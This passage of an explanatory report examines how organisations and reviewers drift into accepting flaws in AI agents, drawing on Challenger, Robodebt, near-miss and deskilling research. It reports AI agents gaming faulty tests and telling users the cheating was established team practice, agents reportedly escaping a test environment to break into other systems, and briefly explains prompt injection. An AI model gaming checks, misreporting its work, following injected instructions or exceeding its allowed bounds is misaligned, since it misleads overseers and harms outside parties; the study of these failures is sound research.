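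In a second set of studies, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. The near misses made the situation feel safer, although participants had not necessarily lowered their estimates of the probability of failure. This differs from the process in which a buyer counts silent approvals as successes and so comes to believe the flaw rate is low. A buyer could know that the agent is wrong about 10% of the time and still grow comfortable approving its orders, so a company that surveyed its staff's estimates would miss the change.

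The way people describe a near miss can change its effect. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, pointed to later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate a danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and become more cautious when they see it as a disaster that almost occurred. A weekly report could truthfully describe the heaters as "sold in full" or as "sold because of a cold spell that nobody forecast".

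Organisations influence which description people choose. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study of NASA co-written by Peter Madsen found that people recognise near misses more often when leaders stress safety over goals such as efficiency. All of this research concerns events with an identifiable moment of luck. An agent's slightly excessive order may never produce such a moment, which would leave no near miss to interpret.

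### Four pressures that keep a flaw accepted

Misreading luck explains how one person accepts a flaw. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) use research on accidents to identify four mechanisms that keep a whole organisation accepting it: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that these mechanisms make companies developing AI prone to the same failures as NASA. Most of the argument also applies, with some changes, to companies that only use AI agents.

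Production pressure makes caution harder and shifts the burden of proof onto whoever objects, as on the night before Challenger's launch. In a purchasing team, the software may be designed in a way that does the same. If a buyer can approve an order with one click but must write a justification to reject it, the company in effect treats every order as sound until someone proves otherwise. Tony Bader, a technology executive, warns in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that human oversight becomes ceremonial when managers have to defend every departure from an algorithm's recommendation. He offers no data, but his claim is consistent with Beck and colleagues' experiment, in which workers flagged fewer errors when they had to supply corrections. The individual buyer experiences the extra effort of checking, but the organisation created it when it set the targets and designed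 the form.

Treating a lack of disasters as proof of safety creates false assurance. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of AI systems released without catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, more capable one. Users of agents face a similar problem whenever the developer replaces the underlying model. The purchasing team may have a record of 2,000 uneventful orders, all from an earlier version of the agent, and the new version may fail in different ways.

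People can come to trust an agent's security on even weaker evidence. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies let agents take consequential actions with less and less human oversight "because it worked last time". Rehberger is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent follows them. He writes that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

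The formula for a run of successes does not help here, because it assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing. If no attacker has yet tried to manipulate a purchasing agent through a supplier's catalogue, a thousand safe orders provide hardly any evidence about the agent's defences. An attacker can also wait until the company has removed its checks. Rehberger's essay makes an argument but does not measure how many companies have relaxed their oversight. Willison worries that, without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm, people may not care about the risk.

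#### Information that nobody puts together

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for how an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem even when nobody conceals anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but senior managers depended on the engineers' analysis, which lost detail as it passed through four levels of review. Before Columbia's loss, engineers described their analysis of the foam strike as incomplete and uncertain. A manager then condensed their presentation into a short spoken summary and left out the uncertainty.

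Barkett and colleagues use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to illustrate the same mechanism. Operators there had come to handle small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them. These workarounds succeeded often enough to become standard practice, so information about the reactor's problems did not reach people with the authority to act on it.

Purchasing has fewer levels, but its information is just as scattered. Buyers see the orders, warehouse staff see the stock and accountants see the losses. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent makes ten bad orders a week and each loses the company 50, for a total of 26,000 a year. If the orders go to ten warehouses, each manager sees one loss of 50 a week. A rule that managers must report any loss above 500 won't alert head office to the problem, even if all ten follow it.

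Workarounds can also hide the flaw. A warehouse manager who returns the surplus to the supplier each month will reduce the company's losses, but will also remove the main sign that the agent is wrong.

#### Overseers who depend on the people they oversee

Witness after witness described the launch decision to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident without mentioning NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference about the launch. The safety offices got their money and authority from the organisation they were supposed to check.

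Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of eroded oversight. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American aviation regulator. The regulator had come to rely on decades of successful cooperation with Boeing instead of independent checks, and its managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

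No regulator approves orders for garden chairs, so internal auditors or the manager who chose the agent are more likely to oversee the purchasing team. That manager has a reason to report that the agent works. Auditors may be independent but still test the wrong thing. If they check that a buyer signed every order and applied the company's tolerance, they will find full compliance, because the agent's flawed recommendations fall within that tolerance. The company may also rely on performance figures from the agent's developer, who wants to renew the contract.

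#### What carries over from developers to users

The comparison between a purchasing department and NASA has limits. A shuttle flight either returned safely or ended in disaster, whereas an over-ordering agent causes a small loss every week, which the company could measure if it chose to. Such a company comes to treat the flaw as normal less through luck than by classifying the losses as ordinary. The flaw should be easier to correct once somebody adds up the losses, but no accident will force anyone to do so.

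Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and that they have no proof that AI developers are normalising deviance. A developer that relaxes a safety policy may have learned that the old one was too strict. They suggest checking whether the change followed new safety information, which would suggest learning, or a competitive event such as a rival's release, which would suggest normalisation. A purchasing team that raised its limit from 8 weeks' stock to 17 could apply the same test. The team probably learned something if it made the change after a study of storage costs, but probably not if it did so during the busiest month of the year because the queue was too long.

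### Robodebt

For years, the Australian government accepted a known error in the output of Robodebt, its automated debt-calculation system, while officials, a tribunal and the people affected all objected. Robodebt was not an AI agent, because it applied a fixed rule and did not plan or choose its own steps. A Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 documented in detail who had known about the flaw.

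Australian welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, usually a year. The scheme wrongly assumed that the income was spread evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the average was higher, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person proved otherwise.

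Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging their earnings over the year would assign them A$1,000 every fortnight. They would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and would receive a demand for money they did not owe. For people with steady earnings all year, the calculation gave roughly the right answer, so the scheme's output was not always obviously absurd.

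Government staff used to investigate such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt passed that work to the recipients, many of whom no longer had payslips from years earlier. This reversed the burden of proof, much as NASA's managers had done with the Thiokol engineers.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 still stated that no new legislation was needed. After the national launch in 2016, recipients and welfare advocates complained publicly, and some front-line staff objected inside the agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not resolve whether it was legal. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled that investigation.

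Rulings against the scheme also failed to stop it. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and similar decisions followed. The government did not appeal. It complied in those cases and kept using the same method to send demands to other people. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were binding only in the case decided, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find them. An appeal would have risked a public ruling with much wider effect.

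When a purchasing team corrects an order without fixing the agent's forecasting, each correction resolves one person's complaint but leaves the error rate unchanged for everyone else.

An outside law firm also concluded in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

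All four mechanisms were present in Robodebt. Ministers had counted the expected savings in the budget, legal advice critical of the scheme stayed inside departments, and the Ombudsman depended on those departments for information. Recipients who paid without arguing made the debts look valid. But Robodebt fits Vaughan's account less well than Challenger does. Vaughan describes people who sincerely believe that a flaw is safe and share what they know through the proper channels. The Royal Commission found that some officials knew or suspected that the scheme was unlawful and kept this from others. Concealment and self-interest explain part of what happened, and training staff to recognise gradual drift would not have prevented that part.

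In a more recent incident cited by Barkett and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. This shows that agents can cause harm outside the limits people set for them, but it does not show reviewers approving the same bad recommendation until it seemed normal. Robodebt is a closer parallel to that process.

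### When agents call a shortcut normal

Companies increasingly run several agents together, and these agents read each other's messages. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether one agent's account of breaking a rule would affect the others. They gave 1,260 agents, in 420 teams of three, short coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

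Each team also had a fourth member, which the researchers controlled. In some teams, it said it had cheated on its own faulty test and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In others, it said it had left the faulty test failing and had reported this. In the rest, it stayed silent.

| Message from the fourth member | Agents that cheated | Cheating agents that called it normal |
|---|---|---|
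| Admitted cheating | 66.2% | 13.7% |
| Silent | 62.9% | 3.4% |
| Reported the fault honestly | 55.7% | – |

The admission raised cheating only slightly on average, but agents that cheated were four times as likely to describe what they had done as normal or standard practice with the admission as without it. Because the admission may have changed which agents cheated, comparing only those agents could be misleading. Counting all agents avoids this problem and gives a similar ratio, with 9.0% describing their cheating this way with the admission and 2.1% without it.

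The agents' wording is more worrying than the percentages. They wrote of "the team norm" and seldom repeated that everyone cheats. One told its user that it was "following the team's established practice", although the practice consisted of a single message. At NASA, a precedent was at least based on a flight that people had survived and reviewed. A manager who reads that an agent followed an established practice may assume that somebody once approved it, and approve the work for that reason.

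The average also hides large differences between models. Agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent colleague, 98% after the admission and 45% after the honest message. Two Claude models never cheated and usually told the user about the colleague's cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated but never read the message, because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed. A company therefore can't use the overall figures to predict how its own agents would respond.

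Two AI models coded the agents' texts and agreed on 93% of the codes for claims of normality, but such claims were so rare that much of this agreement could have been chance. A human coder who did not know which message an agent had seen found 7 claims among 56 cheating agents after the admission and none among 52 with a silent colleague, so unreliable coding probably doesn't account for the effect. The larger limitation is that each agent saw one message during one task, so the experiment shows how quickly a justification can spread, but not how a standard shifts through months of use. It also didn't test whether human reviewers accepted the excuse.

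### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Challenger, Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and Robodebt all led to public inquiries because they caused great harm. Inquiries rarely examine organisations that tolerated a flaw for 20 years without serious consequences. These four cases can therefore show how normalisation works, but not how often it does harm, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge.

An invented example shows how misleading such a selection could be. Suppose 1,000 companies tolerate a known flaw in an agent and 10 of them suffer a serious loss, while 1,000 others correct every known flaw and 2 suffer such a loss. Investigators who studied only the 12 losses would find tolerance in 10 of them, or 83%, even though 99% of the tolerant companies suffered no serious loss. Tolerance multiplies the risk by five in this example, but the investigators would also find it in 83% of losses if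 it had no effect and 83% of all companies tolerated flaws. To tell these possibilities apart, they would have to study companies that suffered no loss.

Every shuttle flight had many anomalies, most of which never destroyed anything. After an accident, investigators know which one mattered and can trace its history through the records, but people at the time had to judge which of the many anomalies mattered. A search of any large organisation's records would probably turn up dozens of accepted faults with a similar history of reviews, waivers and reassuring results.

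Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies that found signs of normalisation in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review is good evidence that normalisation occurs in many industries, but it does not establish how dangerous it is. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments are less open to the objection, because the researchers decided which outcome participants read about. They provide independent evidence that people give too much credit to a lucky escape, but they also do not show that companies suffer for it.

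Tolerating a flaw can also be the right decision. If an agent's over-orders cost a company 500 a week and correcting its forecasts would cost 100,000, the correction would take nearly four years to pay for itself, and the company might replace the agent before then. A manager who made that calculation, recorded the weekly cost and agreed to review the decision if it doubled would have accepted a known cost. A team that has normalised the same flaw may not know that it once cost 500 a week, or notice when the cost reaches 1,000.

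## How long use changes the reviewer's own judgement and skill

If a company restores its original limits on stock, its buyers may no longer be able to apply them. After months with an agent that over-orders garden chairs, one buyer may think 17 weeks' stock is sensible. Another may have forgotten how to estimate demand for chairs because they haven't done it since the agent arrived. Both could approve flawed orders no matter how carefully they checked them.

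Without the agent, the buyer whose standard has moved towards the agent's would order too much, as the agent does. The buyer who has lost skill would order too much of some items and too little of others. In signal detection terms, a moved standard is mainly a change in criterion, and lost skill is a fall in sensitivity.

### Errors that continue after the advice stops

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI system's errors after its help ends. Participants classified pictures of fictional tissue samples as diseased or healthy. Each sample contained 2,500 dark and light cells, and the correct label depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI mislabelled every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells and labelled the rest correctly. Its errors were easy to spot, since people working alone misclassified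 only 5% to 7% of such samples.

In the first experiment, with 169 students, those helped by the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples that it got wrong, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, included a phase with the AI switched off. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

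| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, alone then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, errors halved when the AI's help ended but were still more than three times as common as among people who had never had it. In Experiment 3, errors hardly fell after the help ended. People who started without the AI got nearly all the samples right, but they later followed its wrong labels as often as anyone else.

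While the AI was on, people in both experiments also made more errors on the last five of these samples than on the first five. Vicente and Matute suggest that growing trust, habituation or fatigue could explain this small-scale drift in acceptance.

The later errors look more like a shift in people's standard for classifying samples than carelessness. People who had stopped looking closely would also have misclassified the mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. In Experiment 3, people working alone after using the AI misclassified 33% of the samples with 40% dark cells but only 1% of those with 60%. Calculated from these averages, their sensitivity was about 2.8, compared with 3.2 for people who had not yet used the AI, and their criterion differed by about 0.8 in the direction of the AI's error.

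The results were similar for samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI put an average of 3.7 out of five of these samples in the category it wrongly favoured, compared with 2.7 for people who had not.

Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this, since 81% of the participants in Experiment 3 said they had noticed some. Three years later, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reported the same result in a replication with 243 people. Working alone, people who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Those who had read a warning that AI can be wrong before using it misclassified 15%, which was not clearly different from either of the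 other groups.

These experiments do not show how long the effect lasts. People began working alone immediately after the AI's help ended, and the whole replication took about 13 minutes. They had also only just learned the rule for classifying samples. An experienced buyer has a more settled standard, but will also see the agent's errors for months.

### Bias that passes between people and AI

People may adopt an AI system's bias even when they answer before seeing its advice. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed this in three steps:

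1. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half of the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on these judgements. It answered "sad" 65% of the time.
3. Another 50 people did the task 300 times with the network. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs.

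Before working with the network, the people in the last step answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were working with it, the share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first sixth of the trials to 61.4% in the last sixth. They gave each of these answers before seeing the network's, so they could not have copied it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change.

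The network exaggerated the original bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on almost entirely correct labels with a bias of three percentage points, its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it labelled everything "sad". If the training data contains no other pattern, a model is right most often when it always gives the more common answer. Training an agent on inconsistent approvals from tired reviewers could therefore make it more biased than any of those reviewers.

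Part of the effect came from participants' beliefs about the source. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from another person, the share of "sad" answers still rose, but only to 55.3%. People who think an AI system outperforms them have a reason to learn from it, and they will learn its errors too.

In another task, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots going right. Using a system that overstated the figure by an average of 25 points raised their own estimates by about two points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with this system. Their estimates were about five points too high on average, and the bias grew with use. Participants in the main experiment believed that an accurate system had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. A buyer could therefore fail to notice that an agent had changed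 their judgement.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing such pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who instead saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

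The researchers describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow as they pass between people and AI. Their experiment completed only one round, from people to a network and then to other people. They did not train a second network on the second group's judgements, so further growth is an inference. They also did not test whether the bias lasted. A company that regularly retrained a purchasing agent on the orders its buyers approved would be running the later rounds that the experiment did not include.

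### Losing practice

A buyer who no longer has to work out orders can also lose the ability to judge them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice its operators need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues explain that, under this "irony of automation", the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and grasp of the situation decline, leaving the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most.

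The cases left to the operator are also likely to be hard ones. Suppose an agent handles a buyer's ordinary orders well for a year and fails only when something unusual happens, such as a supplier's bankruptcy. The buyer must then solve a difficult problem without having practised on ordinary orders during that year.

Someone reviewing an agent's recommendations needs skill to notice mistakes as well as to correct them. In a factory, an alarm may alert the operator that the automatic system has failed, but a flawed purchase order looks like any other, so the buyer needs skill to recognize the error.

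Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to programmers. They cite research in which developers who supervised coding agents became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. They also warn that people who learn a job with an agent may never gain the knowledge to review its work. Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on measuring the same people's skill before and after they used an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That suggests they made less mental effort while writing, but doesn't show that they became worse writers.

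### Doctors with the AI switched off

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the system off.

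The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But other things changed between the two periods the researchers compared. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work could have caused the decline.

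The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Reviewing the study for American specialists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

Another result makes the decline harder to interpret. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, these systems generally increase detection. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI only partly made up for it, or something else, such as the mix of patients, had lowered the rate both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

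Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less inclined to take responsibility when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance. If that is right, the doctors may have changed how they looked for adenomas but still been able to recognise them, and they might recover quickly once they knew they were working without the AI.

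A Norwegian trial fits this interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
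| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors' average detection rate rose, mostly because the three who had found growths least often before AI did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase and so counted for less in the average. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would not do much to reassure a company whose buyers use an agent every day, because their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

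The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did too few colonoscopies in the last phase to reveal a change. The trial would also have missed a decline limited to growths smaller than 5 millimetres.

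A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring, but three years of extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. Over a few months, a temporary lapse in vigilance seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill, but these studies cannot show what happens over a career.

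### Auditors who have adapted too

A change in reviewers' own judgement can make an audit useless. Suppose a company asks experienced buyers to judge a sample of the agent's recommendations when it arrives and again 20 weeks later. The agent is wrong 10% of the time on both occasions. At the first audit, the buyers endorse 95% of the sound recommendations and 20% of the flawed ones, so they agree with the agent on

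0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5%

of orders. By the second audit, their standard has moved towards the agent's, and they endorse 80% of the flawed recommendations. They now agree with it on

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 93.5%

of orders. The buyers who did the first audit would have agreed this often only with an agent that was wrong 2% of the time. A manager who assumes that the buyers have not changed will therefore conclude that the agent has eliminated four-fifths of its errors, when it has eliminated none.

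Adding more auditors from the same team would not solve the problem, because they have learned from the same agent and will increasingly agree with it and with one another.

Something similar may already have happened in medicine. Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024), in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Anyone who then judged the model against those clinicians' decisions could have overestimated its accuracy.

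Comparing people's work with and without the agent can mislead for the same reason. In the Polish clinics, detection with the AI on was three percentage points higher than with it off during the same months, but three points lower than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors who worked unaided in those trials had used AI before.

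Asking buyers to write down their own figure before seeing the agent's would not solve the problem either. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and those first answers became more biased. In the measure of self-reliance described earlier, this would appear as fewer sound first figures. Buyers might keep their own figures as often as before, but more of those figures would match the agent's errors.

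An audit therefore needs a standard that the agent has not influenced. This might be sales records or the judgement of buyers who have never worked with the agent.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have always adapted to their tools, and many of the skills they lose are no longer needed. Few accountants can add a long column of figures in their heads as quickly as their predecessors could, and their clients are no worse off. A buyer who stops estimating demand by hand may have more time to negotiate with suppliers.

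Adopting a system's standard can also improve people's judgement. When Glickman and Sharot's participants worked with an accurate system, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Similarly, if an agent judges demand better than the buyers did, buyers who adopt its standard become better judges of demand. But people may learn just as readily from a biased system, and may not realise how much it has influenced them.

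Losing a skill matters for drift in acceptance only if the reviewer needs that skill to recognise a flawed recommendation or work out what to do instead. A buyer who can no longer calculate a reorder quantity by hand has lost little if a spreadsheet can check the sum, but one who no longer knows which items sell slowly has lost the knowledge that made an order for 400 garden chairs look wrong. A programmer can safely forget the exact wording of a command but still needs to be able to see that a program will delete the wrong files. Even the loss of a skill needed for review does no harm if another check reliably catches the same flaw.

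People who stop doing a task may find it hard to stay good at reviewing it. Someone who no longer places orders, for example, may gradually stop noticing bad ones. The colonoscopy studies did not test this, because they measured how many growths doctors found on their own, not how often they corrected the AI. A doctor who finds fewer growths unaided would probably also miss more of those the AI overlooks, since nothing on the screen draws attention to them, but might still be just as good at dismissing the AI's false alarms.

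## Experiments that test for drift

Some of the experiments described so far found that people accepted more bad advice later than at first, but couldn't show why. Growing trust, habituation or fatigue could each explain the rise in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Anthropic's early and late catch rates came from different people.

Suppose researchers watch buyers review an agent's orders for one afternoon and find that they accept 90% of the flawed ones. The buyers may have become more willing to accept the flaw after seeing it repeatedly, but there are at least five other possible explanations.

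| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent got worse, so its flaws became harder to see | Buyers who have never used the agent catch fewer of its recent flaws than of its early ones |
| The orders got harder | Buyers working without the agent also make more mistakes on the later orders |
| The buyers were tired | They catch more flaws after a rest |
| The buyers' standard changed | They order too much even when they work alone |
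| The buyers trusted the agent from the start | They catch few flaws in the first hour of the first day |

A single acceptance rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the first hour with the last would show whether acceptance was high from the start, but a rise during the afternoon could still come from tiredness or harder orders. Researchers need at least a second session, with rested buyers and flaws as hard to spot as those in the first.

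Drift can happen through a change in people's standards, but researchers still need to identify when this is the cause because closer checking would not correct it.

### Performance before and after advice gets worse

Liu proposes a procedure called the Resilience Stress Test, in which researchers deliberately make an AI system worse and measure how much of people's performance survives. They first specify four things:

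- **The protected function.** This is the performance that matters, such as the share of decisions people get right.
- **The baseline.** Researchers measure performance on comparable cases before the change.
- **The challenge.** This is a planned fall in the quality of the AI's advice.
- **The observation window.** It must be long enough to show both the first loss and any recovery.

Liu also recommends measuring how people do when the advice is correct. Otherwise, someone who ignores all advice could look resilient.

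If q₀ is performance at baseline and qₖ is performance in the k-th of K equal periods after the change, the relative performance in each period is

pₖ = qₖ / q₀

Lost performance is the average shortfall, counting any period above the baseline as a shortfall of zero:

L = (1/K) × Σ max(0, 1 − pₖ)

Preserved performance is 1 − L.

Liu applied these formulas to the chess study mentioned earlier. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how 100 people who knew the rules of chess solved 30 puzzles of similar difficulty. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether it was a good one. For half the players, the AI suggested the best move 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. Its other suggestions were bad moves. The other players had the poor AI first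 and the good one later.

Players whose AI got worse made good final moves in 0.696 of puzzles 11 to 20, 0.208 of puzzles 21 to 25 and 0.328 of puzzles 26 to 30. Relative to the baseline, performance in the last two periods was

0.208 / 0.696 = 0.299 and 0.328 / 0.696 = 0.471

The shortfalls are 0.701 and 0.529, which average 0.615, so preserved performance is 0.385. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.322 to 0.455.

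Harder puzzles or tired players probably do not explain the collapse. Either would also have made the players' first moves worse, but Liu compared the two groups and found no clear sign of this.

Recovery was slow even though players learned the result of every move. Of the 48 players with a high enough baseline to analyse individually, only about four returned to 90% of that baseline in the last five puzzles. If the AI gave more of its few good suggestions in those puzzles, better advice could explain part of the recovery.

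A player who copied every suggestion would have succeeded in about 80% of puzzles before the change and 20% after it, for a preserved performance of 0.25. The players did better, but their score of 0.385 does not mean that they resisted 38.5% of the bad advice, because the baseline included the benefit of good advice, which then mostly disappeared. Suppose a player can find a good move alone 35% of the time and stops following the AI's advice as soon as it gets worse. The player's success rate would fall from 69.6% to 35%, and preserved performance would be only 0.50, even though the player accepted no bad advice. Liu's procedure also allows the baseline to be measured without AI advice, which would avoid this problem.

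#### Wrong advice on a single decision

In many experiments, the AI gives mostly good advice with a few wrong recommendations, and its overall quality never changes. For these experiments, Liu looks only at the cases where the AI is wrong and compares how often people are right before and after seeing its advice.

| Task | Participants | Right before wrong advice | Right after it | Change in percentage points |
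|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements about art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
| Trip planning | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

The trip-planning study shows why the first answer matters. Its six versions differed in complexity and in the kind of uncertainty. After wrong advice, people were right 20.9% of the time in one version and 72.1% in another. Most of that difference existed before the advice appeared, so a researcher who saw only the final answers might greatly overestimate how much complex tasks increase people's vulnerability to bad advice.

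Among the purchasing staff, the share who were correct after receiving wrong advice corresponds to the catch rate. Comparing it with the share who were correct before the advice serves much the same purpose as RSR, the measure of self-reliance described earlier.

#### Better calibration without better decisions

Liu also reanalysed a study in which 249 people solved two sets of logic problems with AI advice. Between the sets, some had a tutorial meant to help them judge their own performance. Among those who had judged it badly at first, the average error in their self-assessments fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But when the AI was wrong, the tutorial's estimated effect on accuracy was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to +6.0. The tutorial may have improved accuracy a little in these cases, but a large improvement is unlikely.

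In this study, calibration meant how closely people's opinion of their own performance matched how well they actually did. The study shows that researchers can't assume a training course works just because it makes people better judges of themselves. They also have to test whether people catch more bad advice. The study does not show that teaching people how reliable an AI system is would be useless.

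### Sudden and gradual changes in quality

The stress test is better suited to a software update that suddenly damages an agent than to drift. In the chess study, the share of bad suggestions jumped from 20% to 80%. The purchasing agent makes ten flawed recommendations every week, so the staff never face a drop in quality.

Researchers could still use the formulas if they made the catch rate the protected function and tested it repeatedly with equally difficult seeded errors. Suppose buyers catch 60% of these errors at first, then 40%, 20% and 10% in three later tests. Their preserved performance is

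(0.667 + 0.333 + 0.167) / 3 = 0.39

This score is almost the same as in the chess study, but the chess players were recovering, while the buyers were still getting worse. Drift researchers therefore need to report every test result as well as the average.

Small tests can also make steady performance look like a decline. Suppose a buyer always has a 60% chance of catching a flaw and catches six of ten seeded errors at baseline. In later tests of ten, the buyer will sometimes catch four and sometimes eight. The formula counts four as a loss but doesn't count eight as a gain, so this buyer's preserved performance will average about 0.90 even though their chance of catching a flaw hasn't changed. Testing a comparison group in the same way would show how much of the apparent loss is noise.

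#### Do people notice when the AI changes?

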